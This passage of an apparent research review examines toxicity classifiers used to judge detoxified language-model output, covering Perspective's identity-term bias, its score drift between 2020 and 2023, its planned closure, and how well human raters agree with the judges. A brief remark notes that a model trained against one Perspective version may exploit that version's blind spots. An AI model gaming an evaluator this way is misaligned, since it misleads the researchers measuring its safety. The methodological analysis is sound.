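In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) compared Perspective scores with human labels for 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election, 50 from each 0.05 band of the scale. Five trained annotators applied Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity without seeing the scores. A tweet scoring about 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability of being labelled toxic by a majority of them. The formula above gives the same probability if a tenth of the tweets were toxic.

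That match may be partly luck, because the annotators also seem to have been less likely than Jigsaw's raters to call a text toxic. One of the five labeled only 12 of the 1,000 tweets toxic, and none labeled more than 103, even though half of the sample had scores above 0.5. Perspective still ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899, but its scores were far too high. Recalibrating them on 80% of the tweets cut the mean squared error on the remaining 20% from 0.25 to 0.06.

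Vidgen and colleagues understood Jigsaw's normalisation as a way to keep 0.8 a useful cutoff for moderators each time Jigsaw replaced the model. Detoxification papers mostly use 0.5. The guidance that ModsysML reproduces suggests 0.7 or 0.9 for social scientists who study harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 for researchers who filter toxic text out of their data. The standard toxicity-probability metric therefore counts many texts as failures even though they score below the cutoffs Jigsaw suggested to researchers.

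### Known errors

The best-documented fault concerns words for minority groups. Jigsaw itself has published toxicity scores from a naively trained model, which gave 0.82 to "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", 0.52 to a neutral sentence about being transgender and 0.46 to one about who counts as Muslim. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces the fault to the training set, in which most comments that named a race, religion or gender were labeled toxic, so the model learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity.

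Jigsaw's researchers measured the problem by inserting 51 hand-picked identity terms into toxic and non-toxic template sentences and checking whether the scores depended on the term. To correct it, they added text from Wikipedia articles, presumed harmless, that contained the overrepresented words. They added 4,620 examples to the original dataset of 127,820 comments. Rieder and Skop accept that this works for the listed terms but ask who selects them, since a group missing from the list gets no correction.

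The remedy was also unreliable. Chvasta and colleagues used bias-reducing examples to train a small network to imitate a teacher model. The small network almost matched its teacher on short template sentences, but its AUC fell almost 5% below the teacher's when they padded the sentences with random filler. The guidance in ModsysML's copy still includes a warning that words such as "black", "feminist" or "gay" sometimes raise the score.

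Hartmann and colleagues say Perspective also flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and they cite Sap and colleagues (2019) for the same dialect bias in academic classifiers. They argue that outsiders can measure such disparities but can't explain them. Jigsaw has not published who the raters were, and the cause could be the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments. The raters' identity probably plays some part, since research listed on Perspective API's own site found that it significantly affects how people label comments about identity.

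In a survey of 17,280 people reported in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan toxic. Tuning a classifier to the individual raised accuracy by 86% on average. A judge that gives each comment one score for all readers leaves out much of this disagreement.

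Crude wording raises the toxicity score, while hateful content in coded wording can receive a low one. When MIT Technology Review tried the version Jigsaw launched with, "Trump sucks" scored 96%, the neo-Nazi code "14/88" 5%, and "The Holocaust never happened" 21%. "Jews are human" scored 72%, higher than "Jews are not human" at 64%. A journalist chose these phrases to expose weaknesses, and that version was replaced long ago, but Jigsaw's later tests also found that coded toxicity was hard to detect. On a set of covertly toxic comments, which contain no openly abusive words, Lees and colleagues' new model had an AUC of 0.607 even after further training for that task, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

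Chvasta and colleagues also ran their models on HateCheck, a collection of short sentences written to probe hate-speech detectors. The teacher had an AUC of 0.831 and the small network 0.664. The gap was widest on harmless sentences that negate a hateful phrase, words with swapped letters and implied insults. The small network had done slightly better than its teacher on ordinary comments from Civil Comments. A high AUC on comments similar to the training data, like the 0.974 above, is therefore a poor guide to performance on unusual text, which may well include the output of a steered model.

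Some mistakes come from scoring a text without its context. Perspective gives the same words the same score regardless of who says them to whom. Hartmann and colleagues report that it therefore flags people who quote or answer hateful remarks to oppose them. RealToxicityPrompts has a similar problem, because a continuation may be harmless alone but abusive after its prompt, or the reverse.

Other problems arise when researchers use the score to measure something else. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of Perspective's scores with human labels of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. At the best possible threshold, Perspective's F1 score was 0.33, on a scale where 1 means that it caught every uncivil tweet and flagged nothing else. They also cite a result in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

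### The Jigsaw data and the classifiers trained on it

Jigsaw released much of its labelled text through three public machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. The first, in 2018, used Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity and for subtypes such as obscenity, insult and identity hate. The second addressed bias against identity terms and used Civil Comments, a set of 1.8 million comments from a commenting service that closed in 2017. Crowd workers rated all of them for toxicity and labelled about 400,000 for the identities they mention. The third, in 2020, supplied only English comments for training but tested classifiers in six other languages.

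Detoxify, from the company Unitary, is the open classifier that researchers most often use in place of Perspective. It has a version for each competition, built on BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained BERT) and a multilingual RoBERTa respectively. Anyone can download and keep the weights, which removes the worst practical problem with Perspective. But the labels and the idea of toxicity behind them still come from Jigsaw's annotation scheme. According to its documentation, as quoted by Hartmann and colleagues, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen.

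Chvasta and colleagues fine-tuned a standard BERT only on Civil Comments, and its results give a fair idea of how such a classifier behaves. It had an AUC of 0.701 on HateCheck and below 0.6 on covert toxicity. They also tested it on sentences written by language models. Half of these were texts that Perspective had scored above 0.75 but human raters had called non-toxic, and the rest were selected at random. Its AUC on this set was only 0.651.

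If BERT's mistakes were unrelated to Perspective's, it should have classified many of those false alarms correctly. It did not, which suggests that the public data contains some of the same errors, although the sentences may simply be hard to classify. Jigsaw's larger private teacher model did no better, scoring 0.635.

Suau and colleagues replaced Perspective with a RoBERTa-based classifier because they feared that Google might discontinue the service. They report an AUC of 0.98 and "high agreement" with Perspective, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each classifier flagged a tenth of all texts, a kappa of 0.66 would mean that about three in ten of the texts flagged by one were not flagged by the other. This agreement is close enough to preserve large differences between controls, but absolute toxicity rates from the two judges are not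 interchangeable.

### Judges with other origins

Researchers created ToxiGen to try to cover the implicit hate that comment-based classifiers miss. They used GPT-3 to generate this public dataset of about 274,000 sentences, both toxic and harmless, about 13 minority groups. Few of the sentences contain slurs or swearwords, so a classifier trained on them can't rely on vocabulary alone. The researchers used the dataset to fine-tune RoBERTa and HateBERT, a BERT model trained further on abusive forum posts. These classifiers complement Perspective more than they replace it, because ToxiGen doesn't cover personal insults that mention no group.

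Llama Guard from Meta and ShieldGemma from Google are language models fine-tuned to check users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. The evaluator writes a policy, such as a definition of harassment, and the model labels the text as violating it or not. The probability of the label's first token ("unsafe" or "yes") can serve as a score. Hartmann and colleagues consider it an improvement that the evaluator can state the definition and even supply context. They also note that the measurement then depends on the prompt, and researchers rarely keep track of prompt versions, so two papers that both report "toxicity by Llama Guard" may have measured different things.

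OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free online service with thirteen fixed categories. It is built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Clients normally call it through an alias for the latest version, and OpenAI can change the model behind that alias. Hartmann and colleagues think the endpoint creates the same dependence that Perspective did.

The remaining option is a general language model prompted with a definition of toxicity and told to rate text against it. Corbo and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that these ratings correlate with Perspective's and vary with the model, the wording of the prompt and the language. The correlation is ambiguous evidence of quality, because it would appear if both judges detected toxicity correctly or if both rated swearing as too toxic.

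Recent comparisons do not establish which of these judges is most accurate on model-written text. Hartmann and colleagues assessed the judges' documentation and design without running them, and concluded that none has both a fixed version and a clear definition of what it measures. They cite a 2025 evaluation on hate speech in real-world posts, in which Perspective performed very poorly but still beat the academic classifiers. An open judge is easier to audit than Perspective, and its results are easier to reproduce, but an evaluator has no grounds to assume it is more accurate until someone has checked it against human labels for the text in question.

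### Lineage

It is still unclear whether Perspective was trained on the same comments that Jigsaw released publicly. Jigsaw states in *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* that it publicly shared its "evaluations, training data and benchmarks", which suggests at least some overlap. Chvasta and colleagues also trained their private teacher model partly on Civil Comments. On the other hand, Rieder and Skop report that Jigsaw called its training comments "proprietary". Lees and colleagues treated Civil Comments as new to their models, whose 38 million training records came from client traffic.

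The English service probably learned from some of the public comments and a much larger private collection, in a mix that changed over time. The evidence that the service's training data and the public dataset share an annotation scheme is stronger than the evidence that they share text. Jigsaw has not published the full training set, the annotators' backgrounds or a record of which English model ran when. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines before it closes the service at the end of 2026.

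| Judge | Training text | Source of labels | Base architecture | Can an evaluator fix the version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, English | Comments from Wikipedia, news sites and forums; full set unpublished | Crowd workers under Jigsaw's scheme | Word-vector networks at first; later versions unconfirmed | No |
| Perspective, ten languages added in 2021 | 38 million records from client traffic, with translations | Human annotators; backgrounds unpublished | Byte-level transformer (Charformer) | No |
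| Detoxify | The three Jigsaw competition datasets | Mostly crowd workers under Jigsaw's scheme | BERT, RoBERTa, multilingual RoBERTa | Yes |
| ToxiGen classifiers | Sentences by GPT-3 about 13 minority groups | The type of sentence GPT-3 was prompted to write; people checked a sample | RoBERTa, HateBERT | Yes |
| Llama Guard, first version | User prompts and chatbot replies | Annotators at Meta | Llama 2 | Yes, if the policy prompt is kept too |
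| ShieldGemma | Largely machine-written prompts and replies | Human raters | Gemma 2 | Yes, if the policy prompt is kept too |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Not published in full | Not published in full | GPT-4o | Not through the "latest" name |
| General language model as judge | Broad web text and the developer's later training data | No toxicity labels required; the prompt supplies the definition | Varies | Yes with open weights; otherwise up to the provider |

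## Can scores from different years be compared?

Perspective scores from different years are not on the same scale. Jigsaw retrains the model behind the service without numbering the versions, and users can't request an earlier one. It announces some updates on a mailing list, but it has told subscribers that it can't announce them all and that scores may change without notice. Researchers who score their own method today and copy scores for other methods from an older paper may therefore be comparing scores from two different versions of the model.

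Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much this matters by rescoring old texts with Perspective. They rescored RealToxicityPrompts itself, outputs from the language models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and outputs from GPT-2 Large, both without detoxification and with each of five detoxification methods.

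### Half the toxic prompts became non-toxic

The published scores for RealToxicityPrompts date from before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the dataset in February 2023, the number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They call this a 49% reduction, although their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The average prompt score fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

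Scores for whole sentences changed even more. Gehman and colleagues had picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and by 2023 four-fifths of those picked from the top quarter scored below it.

| Perspective score of the sentence | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
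| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

Some of the changes were clear improvements. The prompt with the largest drop, from 0.87 to 0.01, introduces an Indonesian football club called Semen Padang. A prompt about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and one about an Indian technology company from 0.77 to 0.01. Most of the largest increases were for prompts with swearwords inside longer words, such as "bullshitters" (0.10 to 0.78), which the older model had missed.

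Corrections like these probably don't explain the whole change. Scores fell by an average of 0.10 over roughly 99,000 prompts, and hardly any prompts crossed the threshold upwards, which looks more like a general lowering of scores plus some corrections. Scores for Perspective's other attributes changed too. Pozzobon and colleagues calculated how far scores would have to move, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one. The distance was 0.097 for toxicity, 0.153 for severe toxicity and 0.189 for threat, so researchers couldn't have avoided the problem by using severe toxicity or threat scores instead.

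The drift also affects which prompts count as non-toxic. Many papers score new continuations with the current version of Perspective but still sort the prompts by their 2020 scores. Pozzobon and colleagues found that rescoring only the continuations made models look less toxic, and that rescoring the prompts as well raised the toxicity scores again, especially for toxic prompts. This is probably because the mildest toxic prompts move into the non-toxic group, where they are among the most toxic. Both groups' averages then rise even though no continuation has changed. For OpenAI's text-davinci-002, for example, re-sorting the prompts raised expected maximum toxicity from 0.208 to 0.219 for the non-toxic group and from 0.363 to 0.424 for the toxic group.

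If the non-toxic 10K subset resembles the rest of the non-toxic prompts, only about 30 of its 10,000 prompts would have counted as toxic in 2023, so its name is still roughly accurate. But it leaves out the 10,000 or so prompts that Perspective had reclassified as non-toxic by 2023, so a subset drawn using the 2023 scores would probably have been harder.

### A leaderboard with several versions of the judge

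HELM adds models over time and keeps the toxicity scores each one received when it joined. In April 2023, when the leaderboard was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored continuations of all 37 models with Perspective and ranked the models by the share classified as toxic. The share changed for 13 models, and the rank changed for 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 0.107 to 0.090. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places even though its share stayed at 0.101. On expected maximum toxicity, 18 values and 21 ranks changed.

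In the full results, four OpenAI models (davinci, text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001) account for every change of more than 0.01 in expected maximum toxicity. HELM's maintainers probably scored those four before an update to Perspective and nearly all the others after it.

The score changes were small compared with the rank changes they produced. These rankings use toxic prompts, which make up about 22% of RealToxicityPrompts, so HELM's 1,000 prompts probably include about 220. With five continuations each, that gives about 1,100 texts per model, and sampling error alone puts a margin of about ±0.02 on a share near 0.1. The models' scores were so close together that a difference of 0.017 corresponded to twelve places, and many of those differences in rank meant little even before the drift.

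HELM's figures don't match those in detoxification papers from any year. HELM uses Perspective's score for the first section of a text that Perspective picks out, while the standard test uses the score for the whole text. HELM also counts identical continuations of a prompt only once.

### What drift does to decoding-time results

Liu and colleagues published their comparison of decoding-time controls in 2021. Deng and Raffel evaluated the same methods with Perspective again in May and June 2023, citing Pozzobon and colleagues as the reason. The table shows the expected maximum toxicity from both evaluations.

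| Method | Liu and colleagues, 2021 | Deng and Raffel, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no control | 0.527 | 0.384 | −27% |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.376 | −28% |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.242 | −33% |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.201 | −36% |

The matching perplexities for the three controls suggest that Deng and Raffel rescored the same text. GPT-2's perplexities don't match, so its continuations may have differed too, and some of its 27% may not be drift.

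The methods rank in the same order on the 2021 and 2023 scores, but the size of their advantage differs. DExperts lowered expected maximum toxicity by 0.213 on the 2021 scores and by 0.183 on the 2023 scores, although as a proportion of GPT-2's score the reduction grew from 40% to 48%. The proportional reduction in toxicity probability, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation, grew more, from 75% to 92%. On the 2023 scores, that share fell from 0.257 to 0.021.

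Mixing the columns causes far worse errors. Suppose that in 2023 somebody had scored a control that did nothing and copied the baselines from Liu and colleagues. The control would have scored 0.384 against 0.527 for GPT-2. That apparent improvement is two-thirds of the one DExperts achieved in 2021, and the score is close to GeDi's 0.363. RAD at its weakest setting (β = 10) scored 0.265. It would have looked better than DExperts by 0.049 if compared with the 2021 figure, but it was worse by 0.064 when both were scored on the same version of Perspective.

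UDDIA, a method from late 2022 that adjusts a language model's output at run time, is a milder case. Its published expected maximum toxicity was 0.332, and the baselines it was compared with came from Liu and colleagues. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's continuations a few months later, they got 0.236 and found no announcement from Jigsaw explaining the difference. They then rescaled all the results so that the least toxic method was at 0 and the most toxic at 1. Most of the baselines hardly moved relative to each other, but UDDIA moved towards the toxic end, so the published comparison had made it look slightly better than it should have. DAPT, which trains a model further on non-toxic text, moved towards the less toxic end.

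UDDIA's published lead over GeDi was 0.031. The lead is 0.006 if UDDIA's rescored result is compared with Deng and Raffel's later figure for GeDi, assuming Perspective did not change between the two rescorings.

### The two rows that Deng and Raffel did not rescore

Deng and Raffel avoided most of this problem, but their results table still mixes versions. Two of the baselines, PPO (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) and Quark, retrain the language model. Deng and Raffel report in their main text that they recomputed the scores of all baselines, but they say in an appendix that they copied the rows for these two from *Quark* (2022), the paper that introduced the Quark method.

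| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Date of the Perspective scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | 0.201 | 2.1% | 32.41 | 2023 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 2022 or earlier |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 2022 or earlier |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.183 | 1.4% | 13.06 | 2023 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.70 | 2023 |

Their reason is that PPO and Quark use Perspective's scores during training. A different version of Perspective would have produced different trained models, so judging the old models by the new version would be unfair. This is a good argument for retraining both methods against the 2023 version, but a weaker one for printing old scores in the same column as new ones, because they could still have scored the old models' text with the new version and noted the disadvantage.

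The exception affects one of the paper's main claims, that RAD matches methods that retrain the model. In the printed scores, RAD passes Quark at β = 50. UDDIA's score fell 29% after publication, about as much as the 2021 baselines' scores fell, which suggests that most of the drift came after Quark was scored. If Quark's score had fallen by 27% to 36%, like those of the methods in the earlier table, it would have been between 0.125 and 0.143. RAD would then need a β above 100 to match it, at a perplexity between 13.7 and 15.9, compared with Quark's 12.47.

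Quark's score might have fallen less than that. A model trained against one version of Perspective may have learned to exploit that version's blind spots, which would raise its toxicity score under a new version. The published table doesn't show which effect is larger. Deng and Raffel did rescore DAPT (0.270), so that comparison doesn't have this problem, and neither do their comparisons with GeDi and DExperts.

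### The end of the service

Rescoring old text alongside new text solves the drift problem, but only until Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for standalone tools like Perspective. It will not help users migrate, and refers them only to unnamed tools "inspired by Perspective's capabilities". No extension or official successor was known by early October 2026.

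The service is in effect already closed to some researchers, because Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February 2026. At the default rate of one request per second, a standard test with 250,000 continuations takes almost three days for each setting of a method. Deng and Raffel tested RAD on GPT-2 Large at 14 settings, which would take about 40 days at that rate, and they thanked the Perspective team for raising their quota.

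Hartmann and colleagues have built an archive to preserve some of Perspective's scores. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, they sent Perspective about 6.2 million records from 77 public datasets and benchmarks, and obtained scores for 5.9 million. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. For each record, the archive holds scores for six attributes, the time of the query and an identifier that links it to the original dataset. It leaves out the text itself because of licensing and to limit the spread of abusive material, so users have to fetch the source datasets separately, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

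The archive covers Civil Comments (almost 2 million records), PolygloToxicityPrompts (847,420) and RealToxicityPrompts (198,231, about what you would expect if the two halves of each sentence were scored separately). It adds a third set of scores for the same prompts, after the published 2020 scores and the 2023 rescoring. Someone could now measure the drift over six years, which Hartmann and colleagues do not do.

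Hartmann and colleagues could not record which version of Perspective produced the scores, because the service doesn't identify it, and the query times are the nearest substitute. If Jigsaw updated the model during the 14 weeks of querying, the archive contains scores from more than one version. This can be checked at least for German, because two German datasets happen to appear in the archive twice. The team scored separate public copies of each, and any disagreement between the copies' scores would point to a change in the model.

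The archive is less useful for decoding-time controls than its size suggests. It has some records linked to papers on controlled generation, including 440 for PPLM and 17,394 for LM-Steer, but it lists no datasets for DExperts, GeDi, RAD or Quark.

A bigger limitation is that the archive covers only existing texts. A language model with a new control writes new sentences, and even rerunning RAD with a different random seed would produce continuations outside the archive. From January 2027, therefore, nobody will be able to score a new method's output with any version of Perspective. A researcher could run another classifier on the archived texts and fit a formula that converts its scores into Perspective's, but the formula would be right only on average. Its errors on individual texts would affect metrics that depend on each prompt's highest score.

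Methods from different years can still be compared by running a new judge on the old text. Liu and colleagues released their continuations, which allowed Pozzobon and colleagues to rescore them. A later researcher can likewise run a new judge on the old DExperts and GeDi text together with the new method's output. Where researchers published scores but no text, there will be no way to connect the old scores to new ones.

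## Do people agree with the judge about steered text?

Papers that rely on Perspective often repeat that its 0.5 threshold agrees with human raters 88% of the time. The figure comes from a footnote by Gehman and colleagues, three of whom rated 100 web documents written by people. They also rated 100 texts generated by plain GPT-2, for which agreement was 80% and the correlation between their ratings and Perspective's scores was 0.65 instead of 0.83. With samples this small, the eight-point difference in agreement could be chance. The 80% figure is still more relevant to language models, but neither figure measures agreement on steered text, after a control has removed most of the toxicity.

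### Ratings before and after detoxification

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, studied exactly that. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text and tried to make it less toxic in three ways:

- **Training filter.** They removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained the model on the rest. At the strictest threshold, 0.05, only 22% of the documents remained.
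- **Output filter.** The model wrote up to four continuations, and the program kept the first one that a BERT classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified. They trained this classifier on Civil Comments so that Perspective would not be both filter and judge.
- **PPLM.** They steered the model's hidden states with a small toxicity classifier, as described earlier.

Only the output filter and PPLM are decoding-time controls.

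Welbl and colleagues had people rate 300 texts for each version of the model. At least three raters from a pool of 49 contractors saw each prompt and continuation. They rated only the continuation but took the prompt into account, so "in nice houses" counts as toxic after "Poor people don't deserve to live". They used Jigsaw's labels, which range from "very toxic" to "not toxic". The texts ran to 100 tokens and ended with a complete sentence, because the researchers had found that 20 tokens can give too little context and that a fixed cut-off can leave fragments such as "ass". Detoxified models seldom produce high-scoring texts, so the researchers oversampled those texts and weighted the ratings to compensate.

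People also found the detoxified models less toxic, and the average human rating fell roughly in step with the average Perspective score. Perspective was therefore a reasonable guide to which model was less toxic overall, but often a worse one to which individual texts were toxic. The table shows the rank correlation between human ratings and each classifier's scores, alongside toxicity probability for non-toxic prompts with texts of this length.

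| Intervention | Toxicity probability | Correlation of people with Perspective | Correlation of people with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| PPLM | 22% | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Training filter (0.05) | 4% | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Output filter | 2% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Both filters | below 1% | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 1% | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Perspective's correlation with human ratings fell under every kind of filtering but rose under PPLM alone, and adding PPLM to both filters brought it back to 0.49. Each correlation is based on about 300 texts, so differences of 0.1 may be noise, but the fall to 0.17 is too large to be noise. The correlation may have recovered because disagreement was worst among texts scoring 0.75 or more, and Welbl and colleagues could find only three such texts for people to rate with all three interventions in place.

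Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the average human rating was far below the score, and the gap widened as the interventions got stronger. After strong detoxification, raters judged most of the texts that Perspective still scored as likely toxic to be harmless, though Welbl and colleagues describe the share only as "the majority". Within this band, the correlation between Perspective scores and human ratings for toxic prompts also fell from 0.65 for the untreated model to 0.13 after the strictest training filter. For non-toxic prompts, it was slightly negative even without treatment.

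Welbl and colleagues print seven texts from a model with both filters that Perspective scored at 0.81 or higher. They include a description of a beer and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons. Five contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur, which is probably why Perspective scored them so high.

Words for minorities also became more common among the flagged texts. Among continuations that scored above 0.5, "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the untreated model and 30.2% of those from the model trained with the strictest filter. One of the researchers checked 50 such texts and considered 32% harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

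### Why false alarms take over

Most of a judge's flags can become wrong even if its error rates stay the same. The judge in the earlier example catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 continuations.

| Toxic texts | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are false | Overall agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
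| 500 | 400 | 95 | 19% | 98.1% |
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 55% | 98.8% |
| 50 | 40 | about 100 | 71% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 8 | about 100 | 93% | 99.0% |

The false alarms stay at about 100 because nearly all the texts are harmless to begin with. If a control cuts toxic texts from 500 to 50, a 90% reduction, flags fall only 72%, from 495 to about 140. At this stage the flag count understates the improvement. If researchers then keep optimising the score, most further gains come from avoiding harmless wording that the judge tends to flag. For this reason, Welbl and colleagues doubted that lower automatic scores would still mean less toxicity to human readers.

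Overall agreement rises as the flags become less reliable, so a high agreement rate after detoxification is poor evidence that the judge still works. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026), two annotators labelled all of a model's outputs before and after knowledge editing and settled disagreements by discussion. Knowledge editing changes a model's weights, so it isn't a decoding-time control, but the same statistics apply. In English, the automatic classifier counted 84 unsafe outputs before editing and 7 after, while the annotators counted 88 and 3. Agreement was 96% both times, and the paper concludes that the evaluation is reliable. But if the annotators found only 3 unsafe outputs after editing, at least 4 of the classifier's 7 flags were false. The classifier was accurate enough to show that editing worked, but too inaccurate to compare two methods that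 left 3 and 5 unsafe outputs.

An output filter can further increase the share of false alarms. The filter removes texts that BERT classifies as toxic, so the two classifiers disagree on most of the texts Perspective still flags. When BERT's label for such a text is correct, Perspective's flag is a false alarm.

### Side-by-side comparisons

In several papers on decoding-time controls, people saw two continuations of the same prompt, one steered and one not, and were asked which was less toxic. This method needs no toxicity threshold, but steering looks far less effective in these comparisons than in the automatic scores.

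Liu and colleagues compared DExperts with plain GPT-2 and three other methods on 120 non-toxic prompts. For each comparison, they drew two pairs of continuations per prompt, and three crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each pair. The workers rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 "10% more often" than they rated it more toxic, and found the two equally fluent. According to Perspective, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 52.0% with GPT-2 to 12.8% with DExperts.

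These results are compatible. Perspective's figures describe the worst of 25 continuations, while the workers saw randomly chosen ones. If every prompt were equally likely to produce toxic text, 52.0% and 12.8% would correspond to only 2.9% and 0.5% of individual continuations. The true rates are probably higher, because risk varies between prompts, but most pairs must still have been two harmless texts. A lead of ten percentage points, if that is what "10%" means, is therefore not small. It may include differences in rudeness too slight for Perspective to flag.

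Kim and colleagues took the majority vote of three raters on 200 samples. They report that people found text from their method, CriticControl, less toxic than text from GPT-2 or DExperts, about as fluent as GPT-2's and more fluent than DExperts'. Perspective also rated CriticControl's text the least toxic of the three.

In Kim and colleagues' sentiment experiment, an automatic classifier rated 90% of CriticControl's film reviews positive, compared with 84% for GeDi and 57% for GPT-2. Human raters comparing CriticControl with GeDi preferred each in 35% of pairs. Kim and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to say which of two positive texts is more positive. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain as well why raters preferred CriticControl to plain GPT-2 by only 41% to 36%, a difference that could easily be chance with 200 pairs. The classifier that scored the reviews also appears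 to have supplied the training signal.

The most detailed comparison is by Suau and colleagues, who tested AURA, their method of damping neurons that respond to toxic text. They used seven models, with 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts per model, and five annotators compared each pair. The automatic figures below are the share of prompts for which their RoBERTa classifier flagged at least one of 25 continuations as toxic. The other figures are percentages of pairs.

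| Model | Classifier: before → after | AURA less toxic | Original less toxic | Equally toxic | AURA more coherent | Original more coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38% → 17% | 37 | 12 | 51 | 10 | 39 |
| Falcon-7B | 38% → 18% | 44 | 10 | 46 | 8 | 23 |
| MPT-7B | 33% → 19% | 36 | 12 | 52 | 15 | 34 |
| Llama 2 7B | 38% → 22% | 37 | 10 | 53 | 7 | 50 |
| MPT-30B | 39% → 24% | 31 | 13 | 56 | 16 | 22 |
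| Falcon-40B | 40% → 24% | 34 | 15 | 51 | 14 | 28 |
| GPT2-XL | 38% → 29% | 28 | 23 | 49 | 29 | 30 |

People and the classifier largely agree on where AURA works best. The four models with the largest toxicity reductions according to the classifier are also the four where AURA had its largest lead among human raters, and GPT2-XL comes last on both measures. For a method with moderate effects, this is good evidence that the gains the classifier measured are real.

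The paper's own statistics are less helpful. Suau and colleagues mark the toxicity result for every model as statistically significant, but their test checks whether the three answers were equally common, so it can give a significant result merely because many pairs were tied. A better test leaves out the ties and checks whether AURA won more than half of the remaining pairs. On Mistral-7B it won 37 of 49, which is very unlikely to be chance. On GPT2-XL it won 28 of 51, which is about what chance would give. Suau and colleagues also say that annotators found AURA's text about half as toxic on average, but win counts don't measure how toxic either text was.

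The raters also noticed a loss of coherence that barely showed up in the paper's perplexity check. On Mistral-7B, AURA raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 6.24 to 6.96, but raters found the original model's text more coherent in 39% of pairs and AURA's in 10%. The perplexity check used human-written text, while the raters judged text the altered model wrote, half of it in response to toxic prompts.

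### African-American English and minority mentions

Steering can also lower toxicity by making the model worse at writing in certain dialects or about certain people. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested this with GPT-2 and four methods: PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic text, and an output filter that kept the least toxic of ten samples. They used non-toxic tweets in African-American English and their equivalents in White-Aligned English.

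They first measured how well the controlled models predicted these tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Without control, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. With strong GeDi steering, it was almost 400 times as high.

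Crowdworkers then compared continuations from each controlled model with continuations from plain GPT-2. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets in African-American English and 50 in White-Aligned English. The workers rated the text from all four methods less toxic, but they found it less fluent for every method except further training, and more than 80% considered GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt. Quality was consistently lower when the prompt was in African-American English. Workers preferred GeDi's text for relevance half as often with those prompts as with White-Aligned ones.

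The differences between individual methods are uncertain because only 50 prompts per dialect were shared among the four methods. The overall pattern is more convincing because it appears in both the perplexities and the ratings. For text that mentions minorities, Xu and colleagues have only perplexities. They trace the problem to biased labels in the Jigsaw comments used to build the controls, and a judge trained on similar labels would be unlikely to reveal it.

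Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective exaggerated the difference in toxicity between African-American English and White-Aligned English in a model's output. With tweets as prompts, Perspective's toxicity probabilities for the untreated model were 72% and 59%, respectively. After the strictest training filter, they were 22% and 14%. Human toxicity ratings of 100 texts per group showed hardly any difference, averaging 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering and 0.02 and 0.04 after, with standard errors of up to 0.04.

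Perplexity can't reveal this sort of harm when the control is an output filter. Suppose a filter accepts every text it likes and accepts texts it dislikes with a small probability ε, drawing new samples until it accepts one. It can make a disliked text at most 1/ε times less likely. Welbl and colleagues show that for a text of n tokens, the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, therefore rises by at most

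−ln(ε) / n

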